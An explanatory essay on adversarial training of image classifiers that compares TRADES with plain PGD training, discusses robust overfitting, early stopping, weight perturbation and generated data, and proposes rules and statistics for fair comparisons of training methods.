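In the matched comparison at the higher weight decay in training mode, TRADES classifies 164 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than plain training does under attack, but 203 fewer without an attack. An application that rarely faces attacks would be better off with plain training.

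The plain network's 0.7-point lead is fragile because it depends on a retrained TRADES network that did worse than the original. At a radius of 0.031, the original TRADES network kept 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the one retrained with the original settings kept only 51.9%. If the retrained network had done as well as the original, plain training would probably have been slightly behind, even with its weight-decay advantage. TRADES's lead in the matched comparison doesn't have this problem, because if that TRADES run also underperformed, the true lead would be larger.

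Pang and colleagues repeated one TRADES configuration, the one with higher weight decay and evaluation mode, with five random seeds and got 53.94% with a standard deviation of 0.10. They report no repeats for plain training. Ten plain training runs by Gowal and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.23, and if the spread was similar here, chance is unlikely to produce a lead of 1.6 to 1.9 points. Repeated runs on one dataset don't show whether the result holds on others. The weight decay was also found by testing plain training, so it may suit that method better than TRADES.

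### Do other groups find the same lead?

Gowal and colleagues ran a stricter comparison. They trained models with TRADES and with plain adversarial training, using a weight decay of 0.0005, the same 200-epoch schedule and the same ten-step attack for both. They chose each checkpoint by its accuracy under 40-step PGD on 1,024 validation images, then tested it with two versions of Auto-PGD and another strong attack. TRADES reached 51.9% robust accuracy, and plain adversarial training averaged 50.8% over ten runs. They said this contradicted the claim by Rice and colleagues.

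The comparison slightly favours TRADES. For most settings, including TRADES, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and reported the one that did better on validation images, while the figure for plain adversarial training is an average. With a standard deviation of 0.23, picking the better of two runs should add at most about 0.13 points, so this bias can't account for TRADES's 1.1-point lead.

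Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, repeated each run with three seeds. They were mainly promoting a third method, so they had no obvious reason to favour either plain training or TRADES. They chose checkpoints using the test images, but did so for all methods. Some runs also used weight averaging, which evaluates the network with its weights averaged over many points in training.

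Together, the three groups provide eleven comparisons with a shared weight decay of 0.0005. The last column shows the TRADES lead in robust accuracy, computed before rounding. All figures come from AutoAttack except those of Gowal and colleagues, who used their own combination of attacks.

| Comparison | Plain, clean | TRADES, clean | Plain, robust | TRADES, robust | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
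| Pang and colleagues, Wide 34-10 | 86.1% | 84.0% | 52.2% | 53.8% | 1.6 |
| Pang and colleagues, Wide 34-20 | 87.0% | 85.9% | 53.3% | 54.2% | 1.0 |
| Pang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 82.5% | 80.2% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 0.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues, Wide 28-10 | 84.9% | 82.7% | 50.8% | 51.9% | 1.1 |
| The same, with 500,000 extra images | 90.9% | 88.4% | 58.4% | 59.5% | 1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, Wide 34-10 | 86.9% | 85.5% | 51.4% | 53.2% | 1.8 |
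| The same, with weight averaging | 87.0% | 85.9% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 0.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, ResNet-18, probably with averaging | 82.4% | 82.4% | 49.3% | 49.6% | 0.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100, with averaging | 62.2% | 62.2% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 0.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, SVHN | 92.8% | 91.6% | 47.7% | 51.1% | 3.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 92.3% | 91.9% | 87.2% | 88.2% | 1.0 |

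TRADES has higher robust accuracy in all eleven rows. That is hard to attribute to chance or to one group's code, though several of the leads are too small to mean much individually. The 1.8-point lead in the results of Yang and colleagues is reliable, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points. Their ResNet-18 shows a lead of 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.26. The SVHN lead is the largest, but those runs also varied most, with a standard error of about 1.1 points.

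Weight averaging almost removes the difference between plain training and TRADES on the wide network, improving plain training by 2.6 points and TRADES by 1.2. With averaging, plain training is ahead under 20-step PGD, by 57.5% to 56.8%, though TRADES is still slightly ahead under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues also found that averaging improved plain training by about as much as switching to the TRADES loss did. Perhaps averaging and the TRADES loss reduce the same kind of overfitting, so a network with one has less to gain from the other.

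### Is it a better loss or a different trade-off?

TRADES usually has lower clean accuracy, so its lead in robust accuracy could come from a different balance between the two. Plain training has no β to adjust that balance, but a larger radius in the training attack has a similar effect. Gowal and colleagues used plain training at 9.6/255 and tested the network at the usual 8/255. It reached 51.8% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher.

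That result suggests that much of the TRADES lead comes from where it sits on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. But TRADES can also improve with a larger radius. In Gowal and colleagues' appendix, training it at 8.8/255 raises its robust accuracy to 52.8% and slightly raises its clean accuracy, although they write that it does not gain in the same way. When each method uses its best tested radius, the gap is again one point. With extra training images, however, larger radii made TRADES worse. These differences are small and come from only a couple of runs per setting, so they don't settle whether TRADES offers a better trade-off or just a convenient way to adjust it.

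### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work also tends to favour TRADES, but not for every type of network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studied fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on other images then gets adversarial training on a new task. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with network size. The advantage was clearest for convolutional networks (which include ResNets) and for hybrids of convolution and attention. For networks built purely on attention, the two losses had similar ranking-based scores.

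A weight decay of 0.0005 is now a common choice. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) used it throughout, with the 110-epoch schedule of Pang and colleagues in some experiments and a 200-epoch schedule for comparisons with leading methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) used the same weight decay and a 100-epoch schedule for its baselines, which were plain training, TRADES and MART, a 2020 method that puts more weight on images the network gets wrong. Its TRADES ResNet-18 had 47.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, two points less than the one from Pang and colleagues and 2.6 less than the one from Yang and colleagues. Scores from different papers can therefore differ by more than TRADES's lead over plain training under matched settings, even when the papers use the same loss, architecture and weight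 decay.

A shared setting can also put one method at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues found that MART worked poorly on the wide network with a weight decay of 0.0005 and weight averaging, so they used 0.0002 for its main result. MART's accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.8% in that result but only 48.9% in their separate test of averaging, which probably used the higher value. The higher weight decay helped plain training and TRADES but seems to have lowered MART's accuracy by almost three points.

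## Is the early-stopped baseline still the one to beat?

A new method that trains on only the original CIFAR-10 images should still at least beat early-stopped PGD training, but this baseline is no longer close to the best result. Adversarial weight perturbation beat it in 2020 without extra data, and the leading network, trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, scores 20 points higher than the baseline under AutoAttack. With that many images, robust overfitting almost disappears, so early stopping makes little difference.

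### The other remedies tested in 2020

Overfitting is an old problem with several standard remedies, and Rice and colleagues tried five of them on a ResNet-18 to see whether any could replace early stopping:

- **ℓ1 penalty:** adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss, which pushes many weights to zero.
- **ℓ2 penalty:** the same thing as weight decay, tried here at up to 10,000 times the usual strength.
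- **Cutout:** blanks out a random square patch of each training image.
- **Mixup:** trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion.
- **Extra data:** adds the 500,000 originally unlabeled photographs described earlier.

They tuned each penalty, cutout and mixup. In the table, "best" is the highest robust accuracy that any checkpoint reached on the test images under ten-step PGD. "Final" is the average robust accuracy over the last five epochs, except in the first row, where it is the robust accuracy of the checkpoint chosen on validation images.

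| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra data | 59.8% | 52.9% |

None of the five remedies finished above 53.1%, so none could replace early stopping. Combining a remedy with early stopping also hardly helped, except when the remedy was extra data. The ℓ2 penalty and mixup led by 0.3 and 0.4 points, but these leads mean little because each comes from the best of many checkpoints across several settings.

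The paper's two tables give different final accuracies with the ℓ2 penalty, but both are well below 53.1%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which is correct. The main table and the text give 44.8%, while the appendix gives 48.6%. The appendix also lists a fall of 8.8 points from the best checkpoint, which fits only 44.8%. But the text describes 44.8% as the best result from either penalty, which can't be right if the ℓ1 run finished at 47.0%.

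Weak penalties did not stop robust overfitting, and penalties strong enough to stop it left robust accuracy equally low on training and test images. Mixup came closer to working, since robust test accuracy kept improving during training, but the results were noisy and clean accuracy averaged only 76.7% at the end.

When Rice and colleagues trained with extra data, they saw large swings between checkpoints but no steady decline. Early stopping was still worth several points in that run because it selected a good checkpoint, even though there was no overfitting to prevent.

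### Adversarial weight perturbation

The first clear improvement on early stopping without extra data came within months. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, attacked the network's weights during training as well as its input images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\rho(\theta+v)\qquad\text{with}\quad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{ in every layer } l$$

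Here ρ is the average loss on attacked training images and *v* is a change to the weights θ. The limit γ on *v* is relative to the size of each layer's weights. It was 0.005 for the wide networks, so *v* could be at most half a percent as large as the weights.

Each update first attacks a batch of images with PGD as usual. One gradient step on the weights then finds a weight perturbation *v* that raises the loss on that batch. The optimizer computes its gradient at the perturbed weights θ + *v* and subtracts *v* after the update. This takes about 8% more time than plain PGD training.

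The idea came from measuring how quickly the loss rises when the weights move in a random direction. In a plain 200-epoch run, the loss around the weights stayed flat until the best checkpoint at epoch 103, then became steadily sharper as the gap between training and test robustness grew. Early stopping selects a network from the flat period, but that network classifies only about 60% of the attacked training images correctly, some 20 points fewer than at the end of the run. Wu and colleagues wanted to keep the loss flat through the rest of training.

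They tested weight perturbation on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attackers, using a ResNet-18 and the settings of Rice and colleagues. In all six cases, the final checkpoint with weight perturbation had higher robust accuracy under 20-step PGD than the best checkpoint without it. On CIFAR-100 with the ℓ∞ attacker, for example, training without weight perturbation peaked at 27.2% and finished at 20.8%, while training with it peaked at 30.7% and finished at 30.3%. The comparison favors the baseline, because only the baseline's checkpoint was chosen using the test images. They also reran the penalties, cutout and mixup with the 2020 settings, and again none beat early stopping.

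The AutoAttack figures are for wide residual networks with 34 layers and a width factor of 10, using the checkpoints with the best test accuracy.

| Training loss | Clean, without | Clean, with perturbation | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 86.1% | 85.6% | 52.6% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 84.7% | 85.4% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| MART | 84.2% | 84.4% | 51.1% | 54.2% |

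The gain of 1.4 points over plain PGD training is the most trustworthy, because Wu and colleagues appear to have trained both networks with the same settings. Each figure is the average of five runs, with a standard deviation below 0.4 points.

Wu and colleagues' gain of 3.1 points over TRADES is probably overstated. Their baseline's AutoAttack accuracy, 53.08%, is exactly what Croce and Hein measured for the original 2019 network, but the clean accuracy in the same row comes from a different network. Wu and colleagues seem to have borrowed the AutoAttack figure, and the 2019 network was trained with the lower weight decay. The gain is 2.4 points over the 53.8% that Pang and colleagues got from TRADES at the higher weight decay, which is still more than the lead of TRADES over plain training.

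Yang and colleagues showed that weight averaging also improves on the baseline. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues combined it with TRADES and a much larger 70-layer network to reach 57.1%, also without extra images.

### Generated images remove most of the overfitting

Enlarging the training set produced much larger gains, and generated images made this possible without collecting new photographs. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image over a series of small steps. The model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, and they used it to generate up to 50 million new images.

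They trained wide residual networks with 28 layers and width factor 10, using the TRADES loss and weight averaging. They chose checkpoints by accuracy under 40-step PGD on 1,024 validation images. Every epoch contained 50,000 images, so adding generated data did not make an epoch take longer. With 20 million generated images, a fifth of each epoch came from CIFAR-10 and the rest from the generated set.

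| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch on validation images | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 86 | 54.6% | 44.9% | −9.7 |
| None | 800 | 88 | 53.1% | 44.6% | −8.6 |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.7% | 63.8% | +0.2 |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.7% | 65.6% | 0.0 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.1% | 67.1% | 0.0 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.3% | 67.3% | 0.0 |

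Without generated images, the network lost almost ten points of robust accuracy after epoch 86, and its clean accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.2%. It was trained with weight averaging and the TRADES loss, so neither is a substitute for early stopping. With 20 million generated images, the best and final checkpoints were practically the same, and longer training improved the result.

The two runs without generated images peaked at almost the same epoch, though one schedule was twice as long. That suggests the timing of the peak depends more on the number of passes through the 50,000 images than on how far the learning-rate schedule has progressed.

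But repetition of the original images can't be the whole explanation. In the 2,400-epoch run with generated images, the network trained on each original about 480 times without any decline, and on each generated image only about five times. The generated images seem to stop the network from fitting the originals too closely.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images in 400-epoch runs with smaller batches. Between the chosen checkpoint and the end of training, AutoAttack accuracy fell by 9.1 points with no generated images, 6.9 with 50,000, 5.4 with 100,000 and 0.8 with 200,000. With 500,000, it did not fall. A researcher with a modest number of extra images therefore still needs early stopping.

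Adding more images still helped after the overfitting had gone, but slowly. AutoAttack accuracy at the chosen checkpoint rose from 54.4% with no added images to 63.4% with one million, but only to 64.5% with 50 million. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the size of the network. Their best result, 70.7%, came from a network with 70 layers and a width factor of 16.

Image quality also mattered. They measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Training with one million images made in five diffusion steps, with an FID of 35.5, gave 57.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Images made in 20 steps, with an FID of 1.8, gave 63.4%. The same kind of network had reached only 54.4% without generated images, so even the poor ones helped.

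With one million generated images, Cutout still did no better than ordinary cropping and flipping. Both scored 63.3%, and four augmentation schemes more elaborate than these scored slightly lower.

### The leading networks

As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' network still led with 42.7% under AutoAttack.

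The second entry on both lists is MeanSparse, a method that modifies one of these networks after training. It scores higher than the leaders under AutoAttack, at 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on CIFAR-100. But attacks that account for the modification reduce its accuracy to 73.1% and 42.3%, slightly below the unmodified networks. The ranking uses these lower figures.

Bartoldson and colleagues kept most of Wang and colleagues' recipe, including ten attack steps in training, the TRADES loss, weight averaging and a weight decay of 0.0005, but changed the scale. Their leading network has 94 layers and a width factor of 16. It trained on 500 million samples, compared with 10 million in a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, and drew on 300 million different generated images.

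Training these networks takes far more compute than most research groups would use for a baseline. Bartoldson and colleagues put their training compute at more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Wang and colleagues' largest network used less, but still took about ten minutes per epoch on eight A100 GPUs, or almost two weeks for 2,000 epochs. Generating 50 million images at their reported speed would add about four and a half days on four GPUs. The early-stopped ResNet-18 trains in less than a day on a single older GPU.

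Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the loss from network size, number of images and image quality. They concluded that the earlier leading network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same training compute, a network less than a third as large reached 71.6%, about one percentage point more than the earlier network.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, by Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), found that extra compute helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. They had trouble reproducing some of the top techniques exactly, and took this as a sign that the results depend on small details of the training setup.

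The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times the compute used for the present leader, which is a very long extrapolation. A small human test gives the ceiling some support. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly. The attack had made some of the images they missed look like another class, so the original label no longer fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three people from the same team are a weak basis for a human benchmark.

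### What the ranking means for the baseline

AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since the network released in 2017. The first nine points came with the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues, which reached 53.4%. Methods without generated images added about four more by the end of 2020, and the remaining 17 came with generated images. Networks also grew during this time, so these gains don't isolate the effect of any technique. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by training with and without one million generated images, and found a difference of nine points.

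Comparing a new loss trained on generated images with the 53.4% network would therefore repeat the mistake of 2019. The loss could get credit for gains that came from the data, as it did then for gains that came from early stopping. This is easy to miss on RobustBench, which marks the leading network as using no extra data because its image generator was trained only on CIFAR-10. The ranking without extra data thus mixes networks trained on 50,000 images with others trained on hundreds of millions.

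The leading models all use the TRADES loss, but this is weak evidence against plain PGD training, which scored only a point lower than TRADES in Gowal and colleagues' matched runs with extra images.

Researchers still test new methods at the old scale, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. At that scale, robust overfitting is as strong as it was in 2020, and the choice of checkpoint can still have a larger effect than a new loss.

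### Do papers report both checkpoints?

Reporting both the best and the final checkpoint is not standard practice. Wu et al. and Wang et al. report both in their experiments on overfitting, but give only one figure per network in the tables that compare their methods with others. Wu et al. take that figure from the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy under each attack. Wang et al. select the checkpoint using validation images by default, although one of their tables also uses "best" to mean the highest PGD accuracy reached on the test images at any time.

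Bartoldson and colleagues don't describe checkpoint selection in their main text. The choice of checkpoint probably makes little difference to their result, since the best and final checkpoints in Wang and colleagues' runs with 20 million images differed by at most 0.3 points. RobustBench lists one network per entry and has no column for checkpoint selection, which can make a difference of nine points for a network trained on the original images alone.

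## How should two robustness training methods be compared?

Two methods should train the same network on the same images at the same perturbation radius, with equal effort spent on tuning each. The same rule should be used to select their checkpoints, and both networks should be tested against the same strong attack. Any remaining lead should count only if it is larger than the variation between training runs. TRADES and the 2017 baseline looked well matched because they agreed on the dataset, the type of network and the radius, but matching those three is not enough.

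### The rules and the errors they prevent

1. Use the same network, training images and radius. Otherwise a wider network or a set of generated images can pass for a better method.
2. Tune the baseline as hard as the new method. Researchers tend to spend weeks on their own method and copy the baseline's settings from an old paper. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) describes how large the resulting error can be, in a field unrelated to robustness. An early version of its benchmark showed gains of 41 points on three audio datasets. The gains vanished once the baselines included a tuned XGBoost model (a standard method that combines many decision trees) on the same features.
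3. Choose every checkpoint by one rule, and apply the rule to validation images. With different rules, one network may be near its peak and the other long past it. Using test images is usually a smaller error. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, chose training settings on test data in ordinary training, on CIFAR-10 among other datasets. The inflation was often small, and the ranking of models barely changed. Treating all methods alike therefore probably matters more than which images one uses, though validation images cost so little that there is no good reason to skip them.
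4. Report the best and the final checkpoint. A method that only prevents robust overfitting can beat plain training by eight points at the end of the run and by nothing at the best checkpoint. Readers need both figures to see this.
5. Finish with a strong attack that needs no tuning, such as AutoAttack. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines for testing defenses could end up with misleading figures. Some defenses also call for an adaptive attack, which someone designs against that particular defense. Warning signs include randomness in the network, changes made to it after training, and a gradient-free attack that succeeds more often than PGD.
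6. Report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy. Otherwise a method can appear to improve robustness when it has only traded clean accuracy for it. If a method has a setting like the β of TRADES, one can adjust it until the clean accuracies match and then compare the robust ones.
7. Train each method with several random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the images, and report the average. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, note that the papers they re-examined had trained with three seeds and reported only the best result. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best of three is on average 0.2 points above the mean.

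### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented unless a source is named. A paper proposes a new loss and reports 57.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.0% for plain PGD training, both measured with a 20-step PGD attack. Both results use the same network architecture, images and perturbation radius. The new method's network is the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and it was trained with a weight decay of 0.0005. The baseline figure comes from an older paper, which trained its network to the end of the schedule with a weight decay of 0.0002.

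Another group then removes the differences one at a time:

| Change | New method | Baseline | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 57.0% | 51.0% | 6.0 |
| Choose the baseline's checkpoint by the same validation rule | 57.0% | 53.5% | 3.5 |
| Retrain the baseline with a weight decay of 0.0005 | 57.0% | 55.0% | 2.0 |
| Test both networks with AutoAttack | 51.5% | 50.5% | 1.0 |

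Stopping time accounts for 2.5 points of the original lead, weight decay for 1.5 and the weak attack for 1.0. But these shares depend on the order in which the group made the changes. Suppose the baseline scores 51.5% with the higher weight decay at the end of training. If the group had raised the weight decay first, it would have credited 0.5 points to weight decay and 3.5 to stopping time. Together they account for 4.0 points either way. Training the baseline at both weight decays and reporting both checkpoints of each run shows the interaction.

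The last point amounts to 100 of the 10,000 test images. If each network had faced its own random sample of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.71 points, and a lead of 1.0 could easily be chance. But both networks faced the same images, most of which are easy for both or hard for both. Only the images on which the two disagree help to decide which one is better:

| | Baseline correct | Baseline wrong |
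|---|---|---|
| New method correct | 4,550 | 600 |
| New method wrong | 500 | 4,350 |

Write *b* for the 600 images that only the new method gets right, *c* for the 500 that only the baseline gets right, and *n* for all 10,000. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

The standard error is 0.33 points, so the lead is three times its standard error. Under McNemar's test, the usual test for such paired results, two equally good networks would split the 1,100 images at least this unevenly about 0.3% of the time.

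A disagreement on 1,100 images is realistic. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six networks were provably robust on each CIFAR-10 test image at a radius of 8/255. None of the six was on 5,206 images, although independent errors would have produced only 766 such images. From their counts, an average pair of networks disagreed on about 1,120 images, compared with roughly 4,500 if the errors had been independent. (Their networks came from a different kind of training, which the last part of this section explains.)

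The paired test compares two trained networks, and retraining with either method would produce a different network. If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, close to the 0.23 that Gowal and colleagues measured for plain training, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.35 points, and a lead of 1.0 points is probably real. With five seeds per method, the standard error of the difference in means falls to 0.16 points, and an average lead of 1.0 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

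If the standard deviation were 0.6 points instead, two single runs of equally good methods would often differ by a point. Even with five seeds per method, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 0.38 points. The standard deviation could be that large, because Mao and colleagues measured values from 0.18 to 0.62 points for their six methods in the same CIFAR-10 setting. One of those methods, STAPS, ranked fifth in their main table, which uses one seed, and first when they averaged over three.

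So one point of the six may be a real gain in robustness. If the new method's clean accuracy is two points lower, even that point might only reflect a different trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

### Should every method use the same settings?

Equal tuning takes more compute than any of the other rules. A 200-epoch run of plain PGD training on a ResNet-18 took Rice and colleagues about 15 hours. Trying 20 settings for each of eight methods would take 160 such runs, or about 100 days on one GPU, with only one seed per setting. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used about seven GPU-years, six of them on prototypes, ablations and early results.

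The alternative, which takes less compute, is to train every method with one published recipe. No method then gains an advantage from a longer hyperparameter search, and results from different papers become easier to compare. Another argument for fixed settings is that a method is less useful if it works only after a long search. *SORA* (2026) argues that if a fast adversarial training method needs extensive tuning to be competitive, one might as well go back to PGD, which is slower but more reliable.

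A shared recipe suits some methods better than others. Among the common values, a weight decay of 0.0005 worked best for plain training with ReLU, the usual activation function. Pang and colleagues found that the same value made the network much worse with four other activation functions, including ELU and tanh, and used a tenth of it for those. Yang and colleagues' MART results were a similar case.

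A comparison of two training methods is easier to interpret if you know which one the training recipe was tuned for. If it was tuned for the baseline, the new method faces a harder test, so a win is more convincing and a loss may only mean that the method needs other settings. If it was tuned for the new method, a win is weak evidence. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trained its baselines with the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of the proposed method, and took their other settings from the original papers. This is fair if the three shared values come from a standard recipe, but it favours the new method if they come from a search on that method.

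Settings that only one method has are harder still, because they can't be shared. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fixed the β of TRADES at 1, on the grounds that plain training has no such setting and tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* kept the original value of 6. Zhang and colleagues had gained almost six points of robust accuracy by raising β from 1 to 5, so fixing it at 1 may remove much of the benefit of TRADES. This makes it more impressive that TRADES still led overall in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

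The main alternative to fixed settings is an equal tuning budget. Each method gets the same number of trials and keeps the settings with the highest validation accuracy. This lets every method use settings that suit it, but equal budgets aren't perfectly fair either. A method with five sensitive settings needs more trials than a method with one, and someone has to decide which values to search. *SORA* measured the budget in time instead of trials, and many of its baselines got at least as much search time as the proposed method.

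The size of the budget can also change the result. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), an audit of networks that learn to imitate physical simulations, therefore recommends including the budget in the claim. Others can reproduce a result stated as "error after at most 12 hours of training under this search procedure", though this is a much narrower claim than one about what an architecture can achieve.

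Pang and colleagues advise researchers either to tune on validation data or to keep to a long-tested setup. Combining these approaches seems feasible when comparing two methods on CIFAR-10. Researchers could keep the standard values for settings that hardly matter, such as warmup, and run nine trials of each method to tune the learning rate, the weight decay and any settings specific to that method. The 18 runs would take less than two weeks for a ResNet-18 on one GPU. Settings that work well for this small network may not be the best for a wide one, so researchers would have to check them with a few runs on a wide network.

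### What happened when other fields retuned their baselines

Careful audits in three other areas also reduced the gains that papers had claimed over an old baseline, but by very different amounts.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied networks that learn from several kinds of images, such as photographs and cartoons, and must then classify a kind they have never seen. They compared eight specialised methods with a baseline, ordinary training on all the available images together, on seven datasets. Every method, including the baseline, got a random search of 20 trials for each test condition. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

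When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using validation images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the specialised methods' averages ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. They also tried two other selection rules, and no method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of the three.

On individual datasets, the rule for choosing settings could determine whether a method beat the baseline. On a version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST with misleading colours, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8%, about the same as the baseline's 52.0%. With settings chosen using images from the test domain, it scored 70.2% and the baseline 58.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that anyone who proposes a method should also specify how to choose its settings. This is compatible with using one rule for all methods, as long as each method's rule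 uses only data available to every method.

This audit is stronger evidence than the 2020 result on early stopping, because Rice and colleagues reran only one rival method. The audit's baseline also beat the best published results on four datasets, but that comparison is less fair because the baseline used a larger network and stronger data augmentation than much of the earlier work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say this does not refute the earlier papers, whose methods might improve with the same techniques. *ERM++* (2023) tuned the baseline further and reported higher accuracy than the earlier baselines and all recent methods on the same benchmark.

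Mao and colleagues (a different group from the Mao and colleagues of 2019) audited certified training, which is closer to the subject here. Certified training trains a network so that a separate program, a verifier, can prove for many images that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof. It is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, unlike accuracy under attack.

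The old baseline is interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each layer could produce under attack. Mao and colleagues trained it and five newer methods in one codebase, with the same seven-layer network and verifier, and tuned each method's settings. The table shows the best newer method's lead over the baseline in certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Published lead in points | Lead after retuning |
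|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

The two large leads mostly remained after retuning, unlike the TRADES lead in 2020. The newer methods usually improved with retuning too, which rerunning only the baseline would not have shown. The small leads shrank until they were hard to tell from noise. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the three-seed averages of the baseline and the best newer method differ by only 0.08 points, less than either method's standard deviation.

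Mao and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of tuning from the effect of their new code, because fixing a fault in how earlier code handled batch normalization also made new settings possible. They give a rough split for one case, MNIST at 0.3, where the baseline's published accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and retuning raised this to 93.80%, so most of that improvement came from tuning.

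The audit has weaknesses. Two of the five newer methods came from a group that included Mao and Vechev, and one of these has the highest score in both MNIST settings. The reported results also seem to come from the same images used for tuning. Neither problem is likely to explain leads of eight points, but both make the smallest differences less reliable.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer for training language models, with ten alternatives. An optimizer is the algorithm that updates a network's weights, and papers had claimed that new ones reach the same loss as AdamW 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The comparison covered models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and different amounts of training text. To limit the computation, Wen and colleagues searched all settings on smaller models, kept tuning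 only the sensitive ones, and extrapolated the settings for the largest models.

Many papers had taken their AdamW settings from the same published recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, a speedup as large as most of the new optimizers had claimed. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW baseline, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Using the same settings for every optimizer would have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

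Stopping time also mattered in Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers, but the risk was stopping too soon, unlike in the 2019 comparison with TRADES. The optimizers' loss curves could cross while the learning rate was falling, so comparing them before the end of training was misleading. Validation loss did not show the late collapse seen in adversarial training, so the end of the planned run was the right point for comparison.

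Even careful audits can disagree. Semenov and colleagues (2025) and Wen and colleagues tested many of the same optimizers at about the same time, but the first group ranked Mars above Muon and the second found Muon faster. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, since Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used much smaller batches, and some of it to how widely each group searched the learning rate. Both groups had tuned their baselines, but the ranking still depended on batch size, which each had chosen partly to suit its hardware.
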